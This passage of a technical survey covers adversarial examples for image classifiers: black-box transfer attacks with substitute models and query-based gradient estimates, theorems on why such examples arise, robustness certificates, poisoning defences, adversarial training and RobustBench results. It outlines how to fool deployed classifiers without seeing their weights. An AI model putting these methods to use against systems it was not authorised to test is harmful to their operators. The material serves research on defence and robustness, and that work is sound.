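Transfer lets an attacker attack a model they cannot inspect. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, demonstrated this on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers for its customers. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST images, and after 36 hours the service returned a classifier with a reported accuracy of 94.97%. They could see the label it gave any image they submitted, but not its probabilities, weights or design.

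For the attack, the researchers set aside what they knew about the training data and started from 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad. They generated 6,400 synthetic images from these, used the service's labels to train a substitute network, and made adversarial examples against the substitute. The substitute was only 67.00% accurate, but MetaMind's classifier misclassified 78.72% of the altered test digits. When the researchers started from 150 real MNIST test images instead, the substitute reached 81.20% accuracy and MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the altered digits.

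A substitute does not need to be a good classifier, because the attacker only needs its decision boundaries to run roughly parallel to the target's. In a second experiment, with 43 types of traffic sign and a target the researchers had trained themselves, the target misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03% of the altered images. The least accurate of three substitutes did as well as the other two or better. Across nine substitute designs, the transfer rate on MNIST ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%, so design mattered somewhat more than Papernot and colleagues suggest in their summary, which says it had limited impact.

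The same approach worked on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, with misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94%. The substitutes were simple logistic regression models, and *Transferability in Machine Learning* reports 800 queries. The MetaMind and traffic-sign results used changes of 0.3 per pixel value, nearly ten times the 8/255 that later became standard. Papernot and colleagues describe such changes to traffic signs as hard for people to distinguish, which seems optimistic. The rates show that the attack was possible in 2016, but they are a poor guide to how often a nearly invisible change would have worked.

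Training a substitute on the target's labels is a form of distillation, done without the consent of the target's operator. The attacker is also training a model, and so relies on the returned labels being the target's actual predictions.

If a service returns probabilities as well as labels, the attacker can do without a substitute and estimate the gradient directly. Raising one pixel value slightly, then lowering it, and comparing the two losses gives the slope for that pixel:

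$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+h e_i)-L(x-h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $h$ is a small number and $e_i$ stands for a change to pixel value $i$ alone. For the photograph with 150,528 values, one gradient would cost 301,056 queries. Practical methods therefore change many pixels together and settle for a rough estimate of the slope. The figure of fewer than a thousand queries in the 2025 NIST taxonomy indicates how much they save.

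Keeping the weights secret therefore makes an attack harder without preventing it. These experiments don't show whether anyone outside a laboratory makes that effort. Papernot and colleagues attacked only models that they had created on their own accounts, and they informed all three companies. Serban and colleagues point out that a threat model describes a hypothetical attacker, who may not exist, and they cite work that finds some of the field's security claims exaggerated. Spam filters and virus detectors are built to stop people who are trying to get past them, but an ordinary photograph classifier may have no such opponent. Serban and colleagues therefore want the risk judged separately for each application, taking into account the effort an attack takes, the harm it does and the chance of recovering from it.

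## Mathematical results on small perturbations and guaranteed robustness

Failed attacks cannot prove that a classifier is robust, so mathematicians have turned to two kinds of results. Some theorems establish limits that apply to every classifier, or every learner, if the data have certain properties. Certificates prove that no perturbation up to a stated size changes a particular trained classifier's answer on a given input. Whether adversarial examples are unavoidable depends on how closely real data match the theorems' assumptions, although people sometimes cite the theorems as proof that they are.

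### Errors on high-dimensional spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task whose geometry they could work out exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere it is on. The number of values in an input, $d$, was 500 in their main experiments.

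On a sphere of radius 1, the squares of a point's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has size about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.045 for $d=500$. Almost the whole sphere therefore lies close to its equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. This is an example of concentration of measure.

Suppose that a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong. The theorem says that the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

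$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt d},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a result about which shape of a given size has the least room around it. On a sphere, the errors are as far as possible from everything else when they all sit in one round cap at a pole. But a cap that covers 1% of the sphere has to reach down to a height of about $2.33/\sqrt d$, and nearly every other point is near height zero. For $d=500$ that puts the average point about 0.10 from an error. Lowering the error rate from 1% to one in ten million raises this figure only to about 0.23.

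A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack restricted to the sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. Gilmer and colleagues then trained 60 models of three designs and found that the models' errors were nearly as far away as the theorem permits. For this task, then, a model could become much more robust only by making far fewer errors.

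The bound does not apply if a classifier makes no errors, which is possible here. A simple network that squares its hidden values has an ellipsoid as its decision boundary, and it classifies every point correctly if all 500 coefficients of the ellipsoid lie between about 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, the network reached such a solution. With a million examples, well over half of the coefficients ended up outside that range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points. The network sums all 500 terms, and at a random point the effects of the wrong coefficients largely cancel, but an attacker can choose a direction in which they do not.

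Images are not spread evenly over a sphere. Using MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains about 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a random image. An ordinary convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, had an error rate of 0.7%, with errors only 1.3 away. The geometry of MNIST would allow errors about five times farther away than the network's. MNIST differs from a sphere, which is the same in every direction, because its digits vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others.

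### Classes that fill the space of possible images

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, replaced the spheres with all possible images whose values lie between 0 and 1, which form a $d$-dimensional cube. Their theorem has two main conditions. The classifier gives the class in question to at most half the cube, and the probability density of that class never exceeds some number $U$. A density of 1 everywhere would mean uniform noise, and a large $U$ means that the images are packed into a small part of the cube. A random image from the class is then either misclassified or within $L_2$ distance $\epsilon$ of an image with another label, with probability at least

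$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

The proof starts with the region of the cube that the classifier does not assign to the class. This region fills at least half the cube, and an isoperimetric inequality for cubes shows that nearly all the rest lies within $\epsilon$ of it. Images that are both correctly labelled and safe must lie in the small remainder. Since the density is at most $U$, that remainder can contain only a small share of the class.

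The formula does not include the dimension $d$, although the cube's diameter is $\sqrt d$, or about 388 for a colour photograph with 150,528 values. If $U=1$, a perturbation of length 1 is enough for 99.97% of images. Spread evenly, it changes each value by less than one brightness step, so no classifier could be robust on such data.

Real photographs are very different from uniform noise, and the guarantee depends heavily on $U$. If a class is uniform but every value stays within one half of its range, then $U=2^{150{,}528}$, and the formula guarantees nothing until $\epsilon$ is about 129. That is equivalent to changing every value by a third of its full range, which would be obvious in any picture. The result is also weak for the $L_\infty$ budgets common in experiments. At 8/255, the formula above gives a negative probability even for $U=1$, and Shafahi and colleagues found that the difficulty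 is largely inherent in the cube.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested the common idea that high dimension itself makes images vulnerable. Replacing every pixel of an MNIST digit with a $b\times b$ block of identical pixels multiplies the dimension by $b^2$ and all $L_2$ distances by $b$. They proved that the best achievable robustness also grows by a factor of exactly $b$, so the enlarged digits are no harder to protect. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, slightly fewer than the 3,136 of digits enlarged to 56 by 56, yet networks were far easier to fool on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this partly to the greater variety of the images, which would mean a smaller $U$. However, they could not measure $U$ for real images, and they conclude that the question in their title is ill-posed.

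*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) points out that the two theorems define adversarial examples differently. Gilmer and colleagues count nearby inputs that the classifier mislabels. Shafahi and colleagues count any nearby input that the classifier labels differently from the original, even if the altered image does belong to the new class. Under the second definition, even a perfect classifier has "adversarial examples" wherever two classes meet.

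### Convolutional networks with random weights

Neither theorem depends on how the classifier works. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, instead study convolutional networks, the type most associated with images, and assume nothing about how the images are distributed. They fix an input and draw the weights at random, as programmers do before training starts. The network sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of its output. With probability at least 0.95, one gradient step of constant length flips that sign. For a typical input $x$, the step is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$. For the photograph above, that is about 1/388 of its length, times a constant that depends on the network.

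The proof shows that three conditions are likely to hold together: the output is no larger than some constant $a$, the gradient at the input has length at least some constant $C$, and the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance $2a/C$. Following the gradient over that distance therefore changes the output by at least $\tfrac{2a}{C}\cdot\tfrac{2C}{3}=\tfrac{4a}{3}$, which is more than $a$, so the sign must flip. Controlling the gradient is the hard part, because a convolutional layer reuses a small number of random weights many times. Daniely and Mehalel split the layer's action into separate frequencies and treat each one as a small random matrix.

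This resembles the linear account, in which many tiny changes add up. The order of the distance is the best possible, since a random linear classifier also needs a change of that order. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, a width that does not grow much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function, which excludes the popular ReLU. An earlier paper, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), did not restrict width but allowed larger perturbations and gave no method for finding them.

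The theorem's main limitation in practice is that it covers networks with random weights, not trained ones. Networks with random weights have learned nothing, so a small change to the input does not overturn a learned answer. The theorem explains why these networks are sensitive to small changes before training, but training might in principle remove that sensitivity. The known theorems for trained networks are narrower, and the 2025 paper cites some for two-layer networks.

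### More data for the same accuracy

Even if a robust classifier exists, a learner may not have enough examples to find it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for two overlapping clouds of points in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is $y\theta^*$ plus independent normal noise in every coordinate. The vector $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate has size about 1, while the noise has a standard deviation of order $d^{1/4}$. For $d=3{,}072$ the standard deviation is around 7, ignoring constants, so the coordinates together provide a great deal of information about the label even though each one provides almost none.

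One training example is enough for 99% accuracy, using a linear classifier whose weights are the example multiplied by its label. The weights are mostly noise, but over $d$ coordinates the noise largely averages out and the small signal adds up. An $L_\infty$ attacker who moves every value by $\epsilon$ can shift the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. The noise makes that sum of order $d\cdot d^{1/4}$, while the signal in the score is only of order $d$, so the classifier tolerates only an $\epsilon$ of order $d^{-1/4}$. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise in each weight by a factor of $\sqrt n$. Once $n$ is about $\sqrt d$, the noise in each weight is no bigger than the signal, and the classifier can withstand a small constant $\epsilon$.

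A cleverer learner cannot do much better. For any learning algorithm, if

$$n\le c\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

for a certain constant $c$, the expected error under attack is nearly one half, about as bad as always giving the same answer. The proof starts from what $n$ examples reveal about $\theta^*$. They give a best estimate for the centre of each cloud, and when $n$ is small every coordinate of that estimate is smaller than $\epsilon$. The attacker can therefore subtract it from each input, after which the two classes look identical to anyone who knows only the training data. The same perturbation works on all inputs of a class and against every learner. That gives transfer between models without any assumption about their design.

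For $d=3{,}072$ the square root is 55, and for the 150,528-value photograph it is 388. These numbers show how the requirement grows, but because the constants are unknown, they can't be used to estimate how many more pictures a real network needs. Real classes are also not round clouds, and a small change to the data model can remove the need for extra examples. If every value is exactly $+1$ or $-1$, a classifier can round each input value to the nearer of the two. This removes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough, although a purely linear classifier still needs many.

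MNIST is nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer sharply reduced the number of training images needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10 it made no noticeable difference. In the same experiments, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network could classify its training images correctly even under attack, but had only 47% robust accuracy on new ones. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew. The last two results are consistent with a shortage of data, although neither tests the $\sqrt d$ law itself.

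### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which more data would not help. The label $y$ is again $+1$ or $-1$. The first input value equals the label with probability 0.95 and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other $d$ values is a normal variable with standard deviation 1 and mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, one of these values predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but the sign of their average matches the label more than 99% of the time.

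An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of $2\eta$, here 0.06, can subtract $2\eta y$ from each weak value. Its mean changes from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, which is exactly what an input of the opposite class would have. The first value is $\pm1$, so a change of 0.06 hardly affects it. The weak values are non-robust features, patterns that predict the label in the data but that a small perturbation can reverse. The theorem says that a classifier with clean error $\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

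$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\delta = 19\,\delta.$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore be right on at most 19% of attacked inputs. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%.

The 19 comes from inputs whose first value and weak values disagree. For example, the first value may suggest $+1$ while the weak values suggest $-1$. Without an attacker, this happens when the label is $-1$ and the first value is wrong, as it is 5% of the time. An attacker can also cause it when the label is $+1$ and the first value is correct, as it is 95% of the time. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases. If it follows the first value, it classifies the attacked inputs correctly and the natural ones incorrectly, so it is right 19 times for every error. If it follows the weak values, that ratio is reversed.

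A classifier that uses only the first value has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. A standard support vector machine puts its weight on the weak features and, with a slightly larger $\eta$, ends up with over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training leads it to the 95% solution instead. The conflict between clean and robust accuracy comes from the task itself, which Tsipras and colleagues built so that the only robust feature is sometimes wrong. If that feature were always right, a classifier could be perfect on both measures. Adversarially trained networks usually lose clean accuracy, but the loss could have other causes. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) describes tasks for which a robust classifier exists but every simple one fails under attack, so the loss may occur only because people are searching among classifiers that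 are too simple.

### Smooth functions need many weights

A robust classifier's scores should not change much when the input changes a little. The Lipschitz constant $L$ measures this smoothness, as the largest ratio between the change in a function's output and the change in its input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a function with too few adjustable weights cannot both fit its training data very closely and be smooth. For $n$ training examples with $d$ values each, and $P$ weights, they showed that

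$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}},$$

leaving out logarithms and factors for the noise. About $n$ weights are normally enough to fit $n$ numbers. Fitting them with a constant $L$ takes roughly $nd$.

The proof bounds the probability that one particular smooth function fits random labels. On data that obey an isoperimetric inequality, a smooth function is close to its average almost everywhere, so the probability that it is near $+1$ on half the examples and near $-1$ on the other half is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $P$ weights contains, up to rounding, about $e^{P}$ different functions. If $P$ is much smaller than $nd/L^2$, the family is too small to contain one that fits by chance.

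The labels must contain some noise, and "very closely" means with a training error below the noise level, so the bound does not apply if training stops before that point. The inputs must also be spread out like a sphere, a normal distribution or a mixture of such shapes, and the weights must not be extremely large. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, removed the condition on the inputs but obtained weaker bounds. One is of order $\sqrt{n/P}$, without the factor $d$. The other is of order $n^{1/d}$ and holds for any number of weights. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, with $d=3{,}072$, the second bound is only 1.004 before constants, which is almost uninformative.

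Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with experiments by Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150 in place of the 784 pixel values, the law would predict 1 to 10 million weights. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion weights, whereas the robustly trained networks of 2021 had 0.1 to 1 billion. The comparison is highly speculative, as Bubeck and Sellke say, because it depends on a guessed dimension and because the theorem uses the $L_2$ norm while the experiments used $L_\infty$. Size is also only a necessary condition for robustness, so a large enough network may still not be robust.

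The law also measures smoothness and fit to the training data, whereas an operator cares about robust accuracy on new inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies the link between them and proves that if a sufficiently smooth function fits noisy training labels below the noise level, its error under attack must be higher on fresh data than on the training set. This is because the fit to noise does not carry over to fresh data, while smoothness keeps the training error low even under attack.

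A small student model's size limits how smooth it can be when it fits noisy data below the noise level, even if it is distilled from a very large robust teacher. Bubeck and Sellke show that the teacher, although it helps choose the student's weights, improves the student's tradeoff between size and smoothness by at most a logarithmic factor in the teacher's size.

### What robust people and constructed classifiers show

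People recognise most adversarial images without trouble, so robust image recognition is possible. Schmidt and colleagues use this against an earlier impossibility theorem by Fawzi and colleagues. They argue that because the theorem also applies to the human visual system, it cannot explain why the same picture fools only the networks. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. Both points can be true. Human vision shows that a high level of robustness is possible on everyday images, but not that a network can reach it by training on 50,000 small pictures without losing a few points of accuracy on unmodified images.

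*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a robust classifier for the concentric spheres, a task that is extremely difficult for ordinary networks in high dimensions. Two random points on a sphere of radius $r$ are almost always about $r\sqrt2$ apart, which is 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer one. If all points closer than a threshold just above 1.41 are linked, those on the inner sphere form a single connected group and those on the outer sphere stay isolated. A small perturbation of a new point doesn't change which group it belongs to, so the classifier is almost perfect even under attack.

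For real images, the crucial property is how tightly they cluster. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data distribution puts a large share of its probability into sets of small volume. A huge $U$ provides the same exception in Shafahi and colleagues' theorem. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the limits from samples of actual datasets and concluded that concentration of measure is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise judges that the sphere bound alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples. The theorems apply to particular models of data and particular learners, and the evidence so far suggests that trained networks are much less robust than any geometric limit would allow.

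### Certificates from random noise

The Lipschitz constant gives a simple certificate. If the score is 3 above the threshold where the label changes and $L=10$, no perturbation shorter than 0.3 can change the label. For deep networks, however, the constant is hard to compute and often too large to be useful.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a smoothed classifier from any base classifier without analyzing the network's internals. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier gives most often when normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every value of the input. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common class A, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up B.

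Now suppose an attacker moves the input by a vector $\delta$ of length $r$. The cloud of noisy inputs moves with it, and the probability of A may fall. The base classifier could assign A to a region of any shape, so one has to find the worst. Among all regions that the original cloud hits with probability $p_A$, the one that loses most is a half-space whose flat edge is at right angles to $\delta$, with the cloud moving straight out of it. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the best way to distinguish two distributions. For a half-space, only the position along $\delta$ matters. The edge lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ ahead of the original centre, and the centre moves $r$ towards it. The new probability of A is therefore at least

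$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac r\sigma\right).$$

By the same argument in the other direction, the probability of B rises at most to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\frac r\sigma\right).$$

Class A is certain to stay ahead as long as the first expression is larger than the second. Since $\Phi$ always increases, one can compare the terms in brackets, and solving for $r$ gives $r<R$ with

$$R=\frac\sigma2\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

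For $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, which differ by 2.56, so $R=0.25\times2.56\approx0.64$. At that distance, in the worst case, both probabilities equal 0.5.

A radius of 0.64 is a modest guarantee. On a CIFAR-10 image, it covers a change of about 2.9/255 to every value. The common $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows larger perturbations, with $L_2$ length up to 1.74. On the larger photograph, 0.64 spread evenly is less than half a brightness step per value. More noise would increase $R$ if the probabilities stayed the same, but noise with $\sigma=0.5$ already obscures much of the picture, and the base classifier has to recognise what is left.

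Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so in practice one estimates it by classifying many noisy copies of the input and allows for sampling error. The certificate holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. Even if the classifier labels all of 100,000 copies A, the lower bound on $p_A$ at that confidence is only about 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 1.9 when $\sigma=0.5$.

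Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test photographs as correctly classified under every perturbation of $L_2$ length up to 0.5. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues raised the figure to 71% by using a ready-made image generator to remove the random noise that the certification method adds before classifying. A perturbation of $L_2$ length 0.5 can change one pixel value by half its range, or all 150,528 values in a picture by a third of a brightness step each.

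### Certificates from bound propagation

Bound propagation works on the network itself. It starts with the range each input can take within the budget, then computes a range for every later value, layer by layer. For example, if a network has inputs 0.6 and 0.4 and the $L_\infty$ budget is 0.1, the inputs lie in [0.5, 0.7] and [0.3, 0.5]. One hidden unit computes their sum, which lies in [0.8, 1.2], and another computes their difference, which lies in [0, 0.4]. If the score is the sum minus the difference, it is at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

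Suppose the label changes when the sum minus the difference falls below 0.5. The method fails to certify this input, although the input is safe. The sum minus the difference equals twice the second input, so it is always at least 0.6. The method's lower bound is too low because it combines the smallest sum with the largest difference, and no single input produces both. This error in the bounds accumulates with every layer. Tighter methods track how the hidden values depend on each other but require more computation, and people often train networks to make the bounds tight.

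Bound propagation gives a certain guarantee and suits $L_\infty$ budgets. The guarantee from smoothing holds only with high probability and is most natural for $L_2$, but smoothing works with a network of any size because it uses only the network's predictions. It needs thousands of predictions for each input, and it certifies the smoothed classifier, which may be less accurate than the original. Shafahi and colleagues pointed out that early certified training methods enforced robustness on the training images, and that this robustness often failed to carry over to test images.

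### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers one norm, one radius and one trained model. A proof for $L_2$ length 0.64 does not cover a rotation or a small bright patch. A white patch of 4 by 4 pixels on a black part of a colour image changes 48 values from 0 to 1, giving a length of 6.9. A backdoored classifier could therefore have a valid certificate at every test image and still output the attacker's chosen label when the trigger is present.

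A certificate also does not show that the answer is right. A classifier that labels every input a cat is robust at any radius. Papers therefore report certified accuracy, which counts only inputs that are both correctly classified and certified. In the earlier example of classes on a line, the poisoner had moved the threshold from 5 to 5.4. An input at 5.2 belongs to class B, but the poisoned classifier labels it A, and one can prove that no change smaller than 0.2 will alter that label. The proof is valid even though the label is wrong. It depends only on the final threshold, so it would be the same if honest training on different data had produced 5.4.

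### Certificates against poisoning

A proof of robustness to poisoning has to include the training procedure. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits how many models one training example can influence. The method divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based on that example's own content, so adding an example does not move any of the others. Training on the same data must also always produce the same model.

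Suppose 50 models vote on a test picture, with 35 for "cat", 11 for "dog" and 4 for other classes. An added training image affects only one model, and at worst changes its vote from "cat" to "dog", which cuts the 24-vote lead by 2. After 11 added images the lead is still at least 2, so the answer is guaranteed to remain "cat" whatever their content or labels. Replacing an existing image counts as a removal and an addition, and can affect two models.

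The drawback is that each model trains on only a fraction of the data. With 50 parts, a CIFAR-10 model trains on 1,000 images instead of 50,000 and is much less accurate. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the correct answer on at least half of the test images against more than 500 added training images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, about 0.02% of its training set.

The smoothing argument also applies to training. The learner flips labels at random instead of adding noise to a picture, trains a model on each of many such versions of the data, and takes a vote among the models. The guarantee then gives a number of labels that a poisoner can change without affecting a given answer. Training so many deep networks usually takes far too much computation, so practical versions rely on simpler classifiers.

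*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) derives both evasion and poisoning attacks from concentration of measure. The argument covers poisoning because a training set can be treated as a single point in a space with one coordinate for each example. Changing a few examples moves that point a short distance, and in a concentrated space that may be enough to reach a training set that produces a bad model.

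Certificates based on voting measure robustness by the number of altered training examples, so they depend on most of the training data being untouched. The image poisons of Fowl and colleagues change every training picture by a small amount, so every model in the vote learns from altered data. The same problem arises in distillation, where a learner could divide the teacher's answers among 50 students. If the teacher's owner has altered every answer, every student learns from altered data and the certificate guarantees nothing.

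## Benchmark measurements of adversarial training

Certificates cover small changes and often require a large loss of accuracy. Adversarial training, the defence that has scored best in attack tests, trains a network on altered images instead of the originals and computes new alterations as the network changes. It comes with no proof of robustness, so testers have to attack the finished network to find out how robust it is.

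### Training on the current worst case

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner part is the evader's problem: finding the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training on the altered images. If the loss is small at the worst perturbation, it is small at all the others, so a perfect solution would withstand every attack within the budget. In practice this guarantee is lost because nobody can find the exact worst perturbation for a deep network.

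On CIFAR-10, each training step attacked every image in a batch with projected gradient descent, using seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. It then updated the weights once, using the altered images and their original labels. Because the update made those perturbations out of date, the attack started from scratch the next time an image came up.

Adversarial training is a two-level problem like the poisoner's, but it is much easier because both levels use the same loss. A weight update shifts the worst perturbation slightly, but near a maximum that shift has almost no effect on the loss, so the trainer can treat the altered picture as a constant. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, proves that this is exact for smooth functions. Deep networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

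Adversarial training changes the picture but keeps its label $y$. If that label is wrong, training pushes the network towards the wrong answer on that picture and on every picture within the perturbation budget around it.

Adversarial training needs a strong attack and a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a single gradient-sign step and allowed large changes to each image, the networks adapted to the narrow set of images this attack produces and had no robustness to projected gradient descent. Their smallest MNIST networks could learn the task from unaltered images, but when trained against the stronger attack, they gave the same answer for every digit. A robust decision boundary has to separate boxes around the training points, which requires a more complicated shape than separating the points alone.

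On CIFAR-10, their wide network had 95.2% accuracy on clean images after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under their strongest attack. Attackers without access to the weights were less successful. The adversarially trained network was 64.2% accurate against perturbations computed on a separately trained copy of it, and 86.0% accurate against those computed on an ordinarily trained network of the same design.

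In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculated how much computation adversarial training takes. They counted in forward passes, each being the computation needed to classify one picture. Ordinary training takes about three passes per picture, one for the prediction and two for the gradient with respect to the weights. Their version of adversarial training takes 27, nine times as many. Attacking each picture takes ten steps of two passes each, the clean prediction takes one more pass, and the weight update takes six because it uses both the clean and the altered picture. By the same count, the seven-step method of 2017 takes 17 passes, almost six times as many as ordinary training.

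Versions that need less computation return to a single attack step, with a random start. They can work, but they risk catastrophic overfitting, where a network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks during training. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), lists this and the amount of computation training requires among four main open problems.

### An explicit price for robustness

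The 2017 objective has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one in a method called TRADES. They split the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. The TRADES loss has a term for each:

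$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f(x;\theta),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D\big(p(x+\delta),\,p(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities for $x$, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when two such lists are identical. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes an answer that changes under attack.

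Suppose a network with only two classes gives a cat picture a cat probability of 0.9, which an attack reduces to 0.6. Its clean loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.31. A second network gives 0.8, which falls only to 0.7, so its clean loss is 0.22 and the divergence is 0.03. Training favours the second network when $\beta=5$, where the totals are 1.66 and 0.36, but the first when $\beta=0.1$, where they are 0.14 and 0.23.

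The divergence term does not contain the label, so a trainer can also apply it to unlabelled pictures. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version that first trains an ordinary network, then uses its answers for the unlabelled pictures as targets for the robust network.

### How RobustBench scores a model

Papers on defences long reported results against whatever attacks their authors chose. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that gives every model the same test. It argues that the leaderboard is needed because more than 2,000 papers on robustness have not settled which approaches really work.

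The benchmark test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks that need no tuning for each model. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack searches for the point closest to the image across the decision boundary, and Square Attack changes square patches of the image using only the model's outputs. A test image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model labels it correctly and all four attacks fail.

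The resulting score is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. The size of the overestimate varies. One CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench is certified robust on 32.24% of test images and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to a network after adversarial training, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to that operation cut the score to 73.10%, and MeanSparse fell to second place.

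These are the best results on three image sets. CIFAR-100 has pictures as small as CIFAR-10's but a hundred classes.

| Image set | Budget ($L_\infty$) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | about 78% | about 59.6% |

Bartoldson and colleagues built the leading CIFAR-10 network, and the CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's table for that dataset. For ImageNet, the clean figure is the average for the ten most robust models, as reported in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The robust figure is the record reported in *MeanSparse* (2024), which raised it from 59.56% to 59.64% under AutoAttack. The older figure of 59.56% is safer, given what happened to MeanSparse on CIFAR-10.

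### What raised the scores

The following results for CIFAR-10 are from RobustBench. The numbers in a network's name are its depth and width, so a WideResNet-70-16 has 70 layers, each about 16 times as wide as in the basic design.

| Year | Network | Added training pictures | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 (TRADES) | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
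| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million generated | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
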